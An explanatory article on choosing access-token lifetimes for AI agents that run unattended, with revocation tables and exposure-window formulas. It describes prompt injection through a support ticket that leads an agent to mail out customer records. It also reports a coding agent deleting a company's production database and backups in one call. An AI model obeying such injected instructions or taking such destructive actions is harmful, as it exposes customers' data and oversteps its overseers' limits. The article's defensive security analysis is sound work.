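# Setting Token Lifetimes for Unattended AI Tools

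## Access tokens, expiry and unattended AI tools

An access token is a credential that a program presents with each request to show what it may do. It is usually a string of characters that permits a limited set of actions and expires at a set time. The time between issue and expiry is the token's lifetime, or time to live (TTL). AI tools that read mail, query databases or update records hold tokens for the services they use, and somebody has to decide how long each token should last.

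Choosing a token lifetime is harder when the tool runs unattended. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but the tool must keep fetching new ones. If a fetch fails overnight, nobody is there to sign in again.

Most of the vocabulary comes from OAuth 2.0, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012. Before OAuth, an outside application that needed someone's data typically stored that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) points out that this gave the application far more access than it needed, and that the owner could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. Under OAuth, an issuer (called an "authorization server" in the standard) creates tokens and sets their lifetimes, so an application can access part of the data for a limited time without handling the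 password.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that sorts its support tickets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the customer's record and files the ticket under a category. It can also send replies. A scheduler starts it, and nobody on the support team is on duty until it finishes.

An agent like this has two parts, an ordinary program and a language model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide that an IETF working group has since adopted, describes how they work together. The program sends the model the task and any results so far, the model's output selects the next service to call, and the program makes the call. These steps repeat until the task is done. Only the program should hold tokens. The draft forbids giving the model access to any credentials, because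 an attacker who can get text in front of the model might get it to disclose them.

At ten o'clock the program contacts the issuer, identifies itself with a client secret, effectively a password for software, and asks for a token. It can also specify the scope, or list of permissions, it wants. Here that covers reading and updating tickets, reading customer records and sending replies. In OAuth, this exchange is the client credentials grant. It suits a program that acts on its own behalf or under an arrangement made with the issuer beforehand.

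The issuer checks the secret and replies with the token, its type and, usually, the number of seconds until it expires. In Hardt's examples that number is 3600, or one hour. The field is recommended but not mandatory, so an issuer may give the lifetime in its documentation instead. The agent's developers need to know which, because a program without the expiry time will keep using the token until a request fails.

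Next the agent requests a record from the customer database, with the token in a header of the request. If it is a bearer token, the database needs no further proof. A companion standard with the same main title, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use.

The database must check at least that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. If both are true, it returns the record. If the token has expired, the database returns an error, and the program may fetch a new token and try again. If the scope is too narrow, the database returns a different error, which a new token with the same scope will not fix.

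None of this establishes who sent the request. Hardt is explicit that the standard gives a service no way to make sure that the program presenting a token is the one that received it from the issuer. A copy works as well as the original, and with bearer tokens the expiry time is often the only limit on the copy that is certain to take effect. (Sender-constrained tokens, which work only together with a private key held by the program, close part of this gap.)

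### Checking a token offline or with the issuer

A service can check a token in two ways, and the choice between them decides whether anyone can cancel the token early.

The first way is to check the token offline. The issuer writes the facts into the token itself and signs it, commonly in a format called JSON Web Token, or JWT. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* lists what the service must verify: that the token is of the right type, names the expected issuer, is meant for this service, has a valid signature and has not expired. Services may allow a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks. Once the service has the issuer's public key, it can make these checks without contacting the issuer, so they are fast and still work if the issuer is briefly down.

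Revocation, the cancelling of a token or grant before it expires, is not on that list. A revoked token still has a valid signature and a future expiry time, so it passes. The example token in Bertocci's standard, which is meant to show the format and not to recommend a lifetime, expires about 245 days after it is issued. A service that ran only the listed checks would accept that token for eight months, even if the issuer revoked it the day after issuing it.

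The second way is to ask the issuer, using the exchange Richer (2015) specifies in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. The service sends the token to the issuer, which reports whether the token is active and, if so, can add details such as its scope and expiry time. The issuer has to take revocation into account, so a revoked token fails the next time a service asks about it.

Checking a token with its issuer adds a call to each request and depends on the issuer being up. Services can reduce the load by caching each reply and reusing it for a while, but a revoked token then keeps working until the service stops using the cached reply. Richer leaves the length of that delay to the system's designers, except that a service must not keep a reply past the expiry time it contains.

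Suppose the agent receives its token at 22:00, an intruder copies it at 22:10, and the company notices and revokes it at 22:15. The copy then stops working at these times, leaving aside clock leeway:

| How the service checks | One-hour token | Eight-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 23:00 | 06:00 |
| With the issuer, replies cached for five minutes | 22:20 at the latest | 22:20 at the latest |
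| With the issuer, no caching | 22:15 | 22:15 |

On these figures, the token's lifetime hardly matters if the service checks tokens with the issuer. But the figures assume that somebody notices the theft within five minutes. When a tool runs while its owners are asleep, the theft is more likely to go unnoticed until morning. Nobody would revoke the token before then, so the stolen copy would work until it expired, however the service checked it.

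Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, treat short token lifetimes as a substitute for immediate revocation. They note that revoking a self-contained token immediately requires an extra channel between issuer and service, for which no standard existed when they wrote. Instead, the issuer can use short-lived tokens that the program can renew at any time. The issuer can then end a program's access by refusing to renew its token, and the program loses access within one token lifetime. They also warn that even when an issuer supports revocation, some servers may receive notice of it later than others.

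### What the agent uses to get the next token

The overnight agent needs at least eight one-hour tokens or thirty-two fifteen-minute tokens to complete its run. To get another token, it must show the issuer a renewal credential, which is anything that entitles it to a new one.

One such credential is the refresh token. An issuer can provide one with an access token, and the program later exchanges it for a new access token with the same or fewer permissions. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuer, not to the services it calls, so fewer systems handle it. Hardt describes refresh tokens as typically long-lasting. They suit access that a person has granted, because the tool can keep working after that person signs in once, approves the request and closes the browser.

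The ticket agent signed in by itself with its client secret. For this method, the client credentials grant, Hardt says the issuer "SHOULD NOT" include a refresh token, which in internet standards is strong advice but not a ban. He gives no reason at that point, but a likely one is that the agent can present its client secret again. A refresh token would be another long-lasting secret to guard, and it would not let the agent do anything new.

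Shortening an access token's lifetime limits how long someone who copies the agent's token can use it. It doesn't stop someone who steals a working client secret from requesting new tokens until the company changes the secret, so the security of renewal needs separate attention. Some systems avoid storing such a secret. In the arrangements that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the platform verifies facts about the program and where it is running, then gives it short-lived credentials that prove its identity. They call static API keys (fixed strings that many services still accept in place of tokens) an antipattern, partly because the keys tend to be long-lived and are hard to replace.

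Revoking a refresh token may not end access immediately either. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that if an issuer cannot revoke access tokens, those already issued remain valid after the refresh token is revoked. If a company revokes the refresh token at midnight, an access token may still work at 12:30 a.m.

### Supervised, session-trusted and unattended access

Supervised access means a person approves individual actions before they happen. For example, an assistant drafts a refund, and a clerk reads it before releasing the money.

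In session-trusted access, one approval covers all later actions until the session ends. For example, a developer might allow a coding assistant to edit the files in one project, then work alongside it for the afternoon without confirming each change.

Access is unattended when the tool has nobody to ask for approval while it runs. The ticket agent's access is unattended even though an engineer reviewed its permissions months ago, because she is asleep when it acts. Access can also become unattended during a job without any change in settings, for example if the developer goes home and leaves the coding assistant running with nobody to answer its questions.

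The standard fields in an OAuth issuer's reply cover the token, its type, its lifetime, its scope and any refresh token. None of them records whether a person is available, so the same one-hour token could be used in all three arrangements. Whoever configures the issuer has to know how the tool will run and choose the lifetime to suit.

When a supervised tool's token expires, the tool can stop and ask the clerk to sign in again, which is rarely more than a nuisance. The unattended ticket agent either renews its token itself or leaves the remaining tickets unsorted until morning. A longer-lived token makes that failure less likely, but it also stays valid while nobody is there to notice odd behaviour.

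### A copied token and a misled agent

Two quite different things can go wrong with the ticket agent's token.

In the first case, an outsider gets hold of a copy of the token, perhaps from a log file. Jones and Hardt discourage putting tokens in web addresses because servers are so likely to log them. The outsider then sends requests from another machine while the agent goes on sorting tickets as usual. Newer protocols for communication between agents still have this problem. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three of them. Google's A2A uses OAuth bearer tokens, and the Agent Communication Protocol uses bearer tokens with optional certificate checks on both sides.

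In the second, the agent misuses its own valid token without anyone stealing it. It may paste one customer's details into a reply to another by mistake. Or it may follow instructions hidden in a ticket it was only supposed to read, such as an instruction to look up other customers and send their records to some address. This is called prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, name tickets and emails among its carriers. They also note that data can leak when an agent is permitted to read it and has a means of sending it, as the ticket agent does.

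Every request in such an attack comes from the right program, with a current token and a sufficient scope, so it passes all the service's checks. A scope that permits sending mail does not specify the recipient or the subject. Surapani and colleagues give "triage these tickets" as an example of an instruction that states a goal but sets no limits a machine could check. A human temp would know that this instruction does not include mailing out the customer list, but the token does not record that limit.

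The exposure window is the time during which a stolen or misused token still works. For a copied access token, it closes at expiry at the latest, unless the thief also has the renewal credential. A misled agent, however, renews its tokens on schedule because it is the program authorized to renew them. Cutting their lifetime to five minutes only makes it renew more often, unless a check at renewal refuses the next token. For example, with one-hour tokens, a copy made at 22:10 is useless after fifty minutes, but an agent misled by a malicious ticket at 22:10 can carry on until 06:00.

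## Lifetimes for supervised, session-trusted and unattended access

The argument for giving unattended tools shorter-lived tokens than supervised tools is that no one approves their actions. A person who approves each action can stop misuse as it happens. Without that person, expiry is one of the few limits that takes effect even if no one notices a problem. 1claw's *Securing Agent Access*, a guide to a service that stores secrets for AI agents, starts from the similar idea that a leaked agent token can do more damage than a leaked human one because agents act autonomously.

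Each premise is only partly true. The conclusion also depends on whether the tool can get its next token without a person's help, a factor missing from the argument.

### What an approver can stop

Suppose a clerk approves every reply the ticket agent drafts. If a malicious ticket tricks the agent into including customer records in a reply, the clerk can see them in the draft and refuse to send it. But an outsider with a copied token can send requests directly to the customer database, and the clerk never sees those requests.

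Expiry stops a copied token from working but does not stop a misled agent, so a shorter lifetime is a poor replacement for a missing approver.

Approval does stop a thief if the service that receives the request enforces it. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, does this with its stage-only tokens. npm's *About access tokens* explains that a program with one of these tokens can upload a new version of a package, but the version goes live only after a maintainer approves it with a second sign-in factor. Someone who steals the token would need the same approval to publish. The thief could still mark existing versions as deprecated, and npm warns that the restriction is not a general security boundary.

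The upload and the approval can happen hours apart, so a build can run at night and wait for a maintainer to review it in the morning. The ticket agent could hold its riskier replies for review in the same way.

Approval enforced by the agent's own platform covers only requests that go through that platform. LibreFang's *Approvals & TOTP Second Factor* describes a platform whose server holds an agent's sensitive requests until a person answers. The company can also require a one-time code from the approver's phone, so that nobody can approve a request with a stolen LibreFang token alone. But if the ticket agent ran on such a platform, a copied token for the customer database would still work, because the database would accept it without contacting the platform.

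LibreFang's server waits 60 seconds by default for someone to approve a sensitive request, then rejects it. Overnight, with nobody there to approve them, it would reject every sensitive request the agent made. An optional setting approves requests automatically when an agent runs unattended, so the work continues but nobody reviews the requests first.

### Approval fatigue

An approver can also miss a bad request that is on the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

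Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

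Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. People guarding their own files may be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful for approval to be a dependable barrier.

Surveys suggest the same, though they rely on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, about a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

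Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

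Many people switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems with agents' handling of files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

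Approval probably works best when requests are rare and plainly important. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, although some of the rejected plans must have been turned down over design rather than safety. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A clerk who approves five refunds a day will probably be better at catching bad requests than a developer who approves two hundred commands a day.

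All this makes "somebody approves the actions" a weak reason for giving a supervised tool a longer-lived token.

### One approval for a whole session

A developer who approves a coding assistant's session at nine in the morning knows what she has asked it to do. By four in the afternoon, the assistant may have read dozens of files and web pages she has never seen. Any of them could contain hidden instructions, and her approval still covers whatever the assistant does next. The main difference from unattended access is that she may be at her desk and notice something odd.

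The documentation for Authsia, a macOS password vault with commands for use alongside coding agents, describes an eight-hour session that the user opens with a fingerprint. Each SSH key, which developers use to log in to servers and upload code, has its own setting. The owner can require a fingerprint at every use, approve the key once per session, or allow its use without a prompt. A developer could therefore approve the keys for everyday work once per session and still confirm each use of the key to the production server.

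npm makes a similar exception for its riskiest action. A person who logs in from the command line gets a two-hour session, but publishing a package during it still requires a second factor, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). (GitHub owns npm.)

A tool that works in two arrangements can have a separate identity for each. Workday's *FAQ* on agent security says that an agent on its business software can have two accounts, one for "delegate" execution (roughly, acting for a user) and one for "ambient" execution (roughly, running in the background). Each account has its own OAuth client. Administrators can set token expiry for the clients of Workday's own agents, so they could give the background account's tokens a shorter lifetime. Workday does not yet offer that setting for agents from other companies.

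### Expiry when nobody notices a theft

The second premise is better supported. Workday acknowledges that an attacker could replay requests for as long as a stolen token remains valid, and that it cannot detect compromised credentials for customers. The customer has to suspect the theft and disable the client.

The lifetime chosen at the start matters more when a token cannot be revoked. Google Cloud's *Token types* lists access tokens for human users as revocable and lasting one hour. It lists access tokens for service accounts, the identities that programs use, as not revocable and lasting from five minutes to 12 hours. An administrator who discovers a copied 12-hour service account token cannot revoke the token itself.

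Expiry is one of several controls that limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. The token's scope limits the thief from the first minute. 1claw lets customers restrict access to certain network addresses or hours of the day, and Authsia says its automation credentials work only on the machine they belong to. Surapani and colleagues want systems to go further and decide whether to allow each tool call when it happens, because they argue that a broad credential granted at the start allows too much. Reliable checks on each call would help against misled agents as well as thieves, and would reduce the need to rely on expiry.

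A theft at night is likely to go unnoticed for longer than one during the day, so a short token lifetime cuts off more of the thief's access. How much more depends on how quickly the company would otherwise detect the theft and revoke the token. Because this argument depends on slow detection and hardly at all on missing approval, it applies equally to a supervised tool whose logs nobody reads, and much less to an unattended tool if an on-call team is watching for strange requests.

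### Lifetimes in product documentation

Authsia and 1claw recommend or demonstrate short-lived credentials for background agents. GitLab also uses mostly short lifetimes in its Duo Agent Platform, where a request uses a chain of tokens to reach a model.

Other products give people short sessions and scripts longer-lived keys. AMD's *Session Lifetime* describes this pattern for an enterprise AI platform, StepSecurity's *Short-lived tokens* for a software build security service, and pgEdge's *Token Management* for a database workbench. Anthropic's *Authentication* guide for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Access tokens* guide for Codex also describe long-lived credentials for automating coding agents.

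| Product | Person signed in | Unattended tool |
|---|---|---|
| Authsia | 8-hour session | 15 minutes in the examples for coding agents; 2 hours in one for automated builds |
| 1claw | Guide covers agents only | 1 hour by default; advice is 5 minutes for build pipelines, 15 for short scripts, 30–60 for long-running agents |
| GitLab | No separate figure | 1 hour for three tokens, 2 hours for one, about 3 days for one |
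| AMD | 5-minute token, renewable for up to 10 hours | Longer-lived API key |
| StepSecurity | 1 to 12 hours | Long-lived API key |
| pgEdge | 24-hour session | 30 days, 90 days (default), 1 year or no expiry |
| npm | 2-hour session | Up to 90 days for tokens that can change packages |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Browser login | 1 year |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Browser login | At least 1 day; 7 to 90 days preferred; no expiry possible |

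The figures mix session lengths and token lifetimes. Session length is how long a person can go without signing in again. One session may use many access tokens, so a long session can use very short-lived tokens. By AMD's defaults, each token lasts five minutes, but the software can keep renewing it until the person has been idle for 30 minutes or the session reaches ten hours.

The 15-minute lifetime in Authsia's examples suits a task that somebody starts and expects to finish soon. Authsia has commands to create, list and revoke automation credentials, but none to renew them. To run the ticket agent overnight, the company would probably set the credential to last the full eight hours, the same as the session for people. It would then depend on Authsia's other limits for protection, which confine the credential to one folder of secrets and a list of permitted operations.

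1claw says that short token lifetimes cause no downtime because its software fetches a new token 60 seconds before the old one expires. The lifetimes it recommends vary with the length of the job. A three-minute build doesn't need an hour-long token, while for a chatbot that runs all day 1claw recommends 30 to 60 minutes. All of these jobs can run unattended, so whether someone is present does not explain the different lifetimes.

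Most of GitLab's tokens are new for each request or workflow. The exception is the three-day token, which an hourly job replaces once it has less than two days left. If a renewal fails, the job can keep retrying for well over a day before the token expires.

### Why scripts often get longer-lived credentials

If a lack of human approval calls for a shorter lifetime, these long-lived keys are backwards, because the credential that nobody is watching lasts the longest. It lasts that long because a script, unlike a person, cannot type a password or touch a fingerprint reader when a session ends.

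AMD's ten-hour session limit can stop an unattended agent overnight. Suppose an engineer signs in at 5 p.m. and leaves the ticket agent to use her session. At 3 a.m. the session reaches its limit, the software can no longer renew her tokens, and three hours of tickets remain unsorted. AMD recommends API keys for unattended traffic. StepSecurity caps its personal tokens at 12 hours, does not let users extend them, and recommends API keys for automation that must run longer. At pgEdge, a service account can sign in only with a token, and the sample command for creating a token sets it never to expire.

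npm has been moving away from this arrangement for over a year. An automated build cannot supply a second factor, so maintainers can give it a token that bypasses the requirement. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new tokens with permission to change packages would last seven days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most, where previously there had been no maximum. Ninety days is still more than a thousand times as long as the two-hour session for people.

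At first, a thief with a leaked bypass token could get round the 90-day limit by using it to take over the account and create new tokens. GitHub closed that route by requiring a person to use a second factor when creating tokens or changing maintainers (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). Starting in January 2027, GitHub plans to stop bypass tokens from publishing directly, though they will still be able to read private packages and upload versions for a maintainer to approve.

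Claude Code's one-year token is for build pipelines and scripts that cannot log in through a browser. Anthropic limits it to model requests, so a thief could use up the subscription's allowance but could not reach the owner's connected services with it. If a background session runs overnight on a personal login instead, and the login expires and Claude Code cannot refresh it, the session stops making progress until somebody signs in again.

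OpenAI warns that anyone who has a Codex access token can start runs as the person who created it, and it recommends an ordinary API key wherever one will do. It also documents a way to reuse a person's Codex login, which renews itself, on a build machine. According to OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, the machine has to save the refreshed login file after each run, and two jobs must not share a copy. If one job refreshes the login first, the other job's copy may stop working, a problem a person would fix by signing in again.

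### Safe automatic renewal

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes another option for programs that run unattended, with tokens that last between one minute and 24 hours. The platform running the job, such as a cloud provider, gives the program a short-lived signed statement of its identity. The program sends this statement to Anthropic, which verifies the signature, checks the details against the customer's rules, and returns an access token. Tokens last one hour by default, and the example in Anthropic's *GitHub Actions* guide uses ten minutes. Anthropic's software repeats the exchange before each token expires, and the customer has no Anthropic key to store.

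So the same company has both a one-year token and a ten-minute token for automated builds, which run with nobody present. The build machine can prove its identity whenever it needs another ten-minute token, whereas the one-year token relies on a person having once approved it in a browser.

OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* guide likewise recommends identity federation where the machine already receives short-lived identity tokens, and treats API keys as the default elsewhere. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* covers both its API and Codex, but according to the *Admin API* documentation, the Codex version is a beta that customers have to request. Companies without access to that beta still need a stored credential.

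npm's experience shows what happens when automatic renewal covers only some of the jobs. Its "trusted publishing" gives each approved build a short-lived credential of its own, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) presented it as a way to stop storing tokens. At first, though, each package could have only one such configuration. Maintainers who built stable and test versions in separate workflows had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token for the rest. GitHub removed the limit a year later, in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

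Safe automatic renewal requires a renewal credential that is harder to steal than the access token. If the tool cannot renew without a person, its credential has to last until somebody can replace it, and a busy team may not want to do that more than a few times a year. If the tool can renew but keeps its client secret in the same file as the access token, a thief can take both, and the short lifetime gives little protection. 1claw's short tokens carry some of this risk because each agent also has a lasting key, which 1claw tells customers to replace regularly.

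The ticket agent can renew with its client secret, so it doesn't need an access token that lasts for months. One-hour tokens would be enough, provided the company stores the secret somewhere safer than the tokens. If the ticket service accepted only a fixed API key, the company would have no access-token lifetime to shorten. It would instead have to decide how often to replace the key and whether to keep it in a credential broker, a separate service that could make the calls without giving the key to the agent.

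## Estimating how much misuse a shorter lifetime prevents

How long a copied token works depends on how close it was to expiry when the thief copied it. Comparing two lifetimes therefore requires averaging over all the times a theft could happen.

### Chance of use and usable time

Let T be the token's lifetime in minutes, and let d be the number of minutes between the thief copying the token and first using it. The calculation assumes that:

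- the thief copies one token, once, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime;
- the token is a bearer token, so the copy works from the thief's own machine until the exact moment of expiry;
- nobody revokes the token before then;
- the thief keeps using the copy until it expires and cannot get another;
- the lifetime does not affect how likely a theft is in the first place.

Under the first assumption, the time left on the token when the thief copies it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The copy is useless if d minutes or less remain, which happens in a fraction d/T of cases. So the chance that it still works at first use is 1 − d/T.

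When the copy works, the time left after first use is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T − d, so it averages (T − d)/2. Multiplying this by the chance that the copy works gives the expected usable time, (T − d)²/(2T), which counts a copy that never works as zero minutes. If d is at least T, the thief gets no usable time.

| Lifetime | Still works after 10 minutes | Expected usable time | Still works after 1 minute | Expected usable time |
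|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 minutes | 98% | 230 minutes | 99.8% | 239 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 83% | 21 minutes | 98% | 29 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 2.5 minutes | 95% | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0 minutes | 80% | 1.6 minutes |

Cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 20 reduces the expected usable time by a factor of about eight if the thief takes ten minutes to start using a stolen token, but only about three if the thief takes one minute. As this delay, d, approaches zero, the expected usable time approaches T/2, so cutting the lifetime to a third cuts the thief's time only to a third.

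A one-minute delay is plausible for automated theft. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that one group of attackers typically handed access to the next within 22 seconds in 2025. A 20-minute token rarely expires before thieves that fast first use it, but its short lifetime still limits how long they can misuse it.

### Calls per minute

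The harm also depends on how much the thief can do in each minute. Suppose the thief wants customer records and takes ten minutes to start. A person opening two records a minute by hand would get about 460 on average with a copied eight-hour token. With a 20-minute token, a script reading 600 a minute would average about 1,500.

Parakhin (2026, *The Bureaucracy of Speed*) calculates the worst case by multiplying the call rate by the token's full lifetime. For a theft, this assumes that the thief copies the token as soon as it is issued. A 60-second lifetime allows 60 calls at one per second (roughly a human pace), 6,000 at 100 per second, and 600,000 at 10,000 per second. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should hold credentials that expire after a set number of calls, though he concedes that a thief could still choose the most damaging calls.

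Multiplying minutes by calls per minute overstates the benefit of a shorter lifetime when the amount to steal is limited. If the company has 9,000 customers, the script finishes in 15 minutes, and the remaining hours of an eight-hour token don't add to the loss. With a one-minute delay, the script takes about 8,800 records on average with an eight-hour token, 7,700 with a one-hour token and 5,200 with a 20-minute token. Going from eight hours to one cuts the usable time by 88% but the average loss by only 13%. A five-minute token would hold the average loss to about 960 records.

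### Detection and revocation

So far, nobody has noticed the theft. If somebody does, the exposure window closes at expiry or when revocation takes effect, whichever comes first.

Let D be the number of minutes from the copying of the token until the services refuse it. This covers noticing the theft, deciding to revoke the token and getting word to the services. At x minutes after the theft, the chance that the token has not yet expired is 1 − x/T. Adding up that chance over every moment from d to D gives the expected usable time:

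(D − d) − (D² − d²)/(2T)

This holds when D lies between d and T. If D is longer than T, expiry always comes first and the earlier formula applies. (The record counts above come from the same formula, with D set to 16 minutes, when the script has finished.) For a thief who takes ten minutes to start, the expected usable times are:

| Revocation takes effect | 480-minute token | 60-minute token | 20-minute token |
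|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes after the theft | 19 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 hours after the theft | 95 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Not before expiry | 230 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Moving from eight-hour to one-hour tokens prevents about six minutes of misuse on average if a team reliably revokes stolen tokens within half an hour, and about 209 minutes if nobody is watching. As a rule of thumb, a shorter lifetime is worthwhile if it is less than the time the company needs to detect a theft and revoke the token. If the new lifetime is longer than that, the saving is small and comes from tokens that were near expiry when the thief copied them.

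Services that check tokens offline stay in the bottom row however alert the team is, unless the issuer can notify them some other way. Even then, some calls can get through before the notice arrives. In one of Parakhin's simulations, an agent making 100 calls per time step made 500 after its credential was revoked, because the notice took five steps to arrive.

*Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues, 2025; not the Hardt who wrote the OAuth standard) follows similar reasoning in its advice to research institutions that share computing services. It sets a maximum of six hours for tokens that services check offline, "in line with typical incident response times", and 25 hours for tokens that services must check with the issuer. The default for both is one hour. The six-hour maximum makes sense if a team needs about that long to respond, because the token expires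 at roughly the time they would have revoked it. But it relies on somebody starting to respond, and the guidance leaves out many kinds of long-running automation.

The US standards institute NIST is stricter. Its draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), since issued in final form (NIST, 2026), recommends that access tokens generally last no more than an hour. It also notes that revocation is effective only when combined with detection.

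Companies are often slow to detect intruders. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days before detection in 2025. Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026), which draws on 661 cases from the security company's response teams, gives three days. Both figures cover whole intrusions serious enough to investigate, so neither measures how long a stolen token goes unnoticed. Even a tenth of Sophos's figure, though, would be about seven hours, nearly the length of the ticket agent's run.

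More encouragingly, Sophos reports that attackers copied data out only 1.87 hours before somebody detected the attack, which is close to the two-hour row in the table. With detection that fast, a one-hour token would already have expired, but an eight-hour token usually would not.

Attackers also favour the hours when the ticket agent is running. Among 321 attacks whose start time Sophos could establish, 37.1% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. local time, compared with about 17% if attacks were spread evenly through the day. Sophos also found that 79% of data theft happened outside business hours, which is only modestly above an even spread because evenings, nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week.

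A leaked credential may stay active even after someone notices the leak. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that 64% of the working credentials it detected in public code repositories in 2022 still worked four years later. It attributes this to teams' fear that replacing them would cause an outage. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, and that the number still active fell by only about 10% after the first month. If these credentials had expired automatically, most of the exposures would have ended without anybody having to act.

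### One copy or continuing access

The formulas apply to a thief who copies one token and leaves. They don't cover an intruder who stays on the agent's machine and can take each new token as it arrives.

*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, an IETF best-practice guide by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, describes two separate token-theft attacks. In the simple one, malicious code in a web page sends the current tokens to the attacker once. In the persistent one, the code repeats the theft, for instance every ten seconds, so the attacker always has the latest token. According to the guide, this small change is enough to defeat short lifetimes.

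They cover web applications, but an agent's machine has a similar weakness. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, notes that the agent, the programs it starts and other code on the machine can often all read the agent's credentials. Any of them could keep passing tokens to an outsider.

Suppose an intruder gets into the ticket agent's machine at 22:10 and the company removes the intruder at 02:10 without revoking any tokens. The intruder has four hours of access whatever the token lifetime, so a shorter lifetime reduces only the access that remains after removal. That access lasts at most 20 minutes with 20-minute tokens and at most an hour with one-hour tokens. With a single eight-hour token issued at 22:00, it lasts until 06:00.

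If the intruder has also taken the agent's client secret, they can request new tokens from elsewhere, and the amount of misuse no longer depends on T. Parecki and colleagues describe a version of this in the browser, where malicious code silently starts a new sign-in using the victim's existing session. The attacker receives a separate set of tokens, so shortening the lifetime of the application's own tokens has no effect. Sender-constrained tokens do not help either, because the attacker can have the new tokens tied to a key the attacker controls.

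Shortening the lifetime can increase the number of leaks that happen at renewal. Suppose a badly configured program has a 1% chance of writing a new token to a log that an outsider can read each time it fetches one. Over eight hours, the agent fetches either one 480-minute token or twenty-four 20-minute tokens, so the shorter lifetime creates 24 chances for a leak instead of one. Each leaked token is new, so it works for T − d minutes after the thief starts.

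For a run of S minutes, a leak chance of p per token, a delay of d minutes and a token lifetime of T minutes, the expected usable time over the whole run is p × S × (1 − d/T). With a ten-minute delay, it is 4.7 minutes for the eight-hour token, 4.0 minutes for one-hour tokens and 2.4 minutes for 20-minute tokens. These figures are small because they include the 99% of fetches that leak nothing. Cutting the lifetime from eight hours to 20 minutes only halves the exposure, whereas under the original formula it would fall by a factor of more than 90. Fixing the log would prevent far more misuse than shortening the lifetime.

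### Damage that takes seconds

Some misuse takes only one call, such as deleting a database or emailing out a customer list. For this kind of misuse, the relevant measure is the chance that the token still works when the thief first uses it, 1 − d/T, rather than the number of usable minutes. With a one-minute delay, that chance is 95% for a 20-minute token and 80% for a five-minute token, even though the five-minute token gives the thief less than two usable minutes on average.

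An agent acting on its own credentials can misuse them without delay. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call removed the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Any token lifetime long enough for the agent to do its work would also have allowed the deletion. PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). The hosting company's service did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

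Keeping tokens away from the agent would not have been enough either. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that an agent that holds no secret can still make a destructive call it has permission to make.

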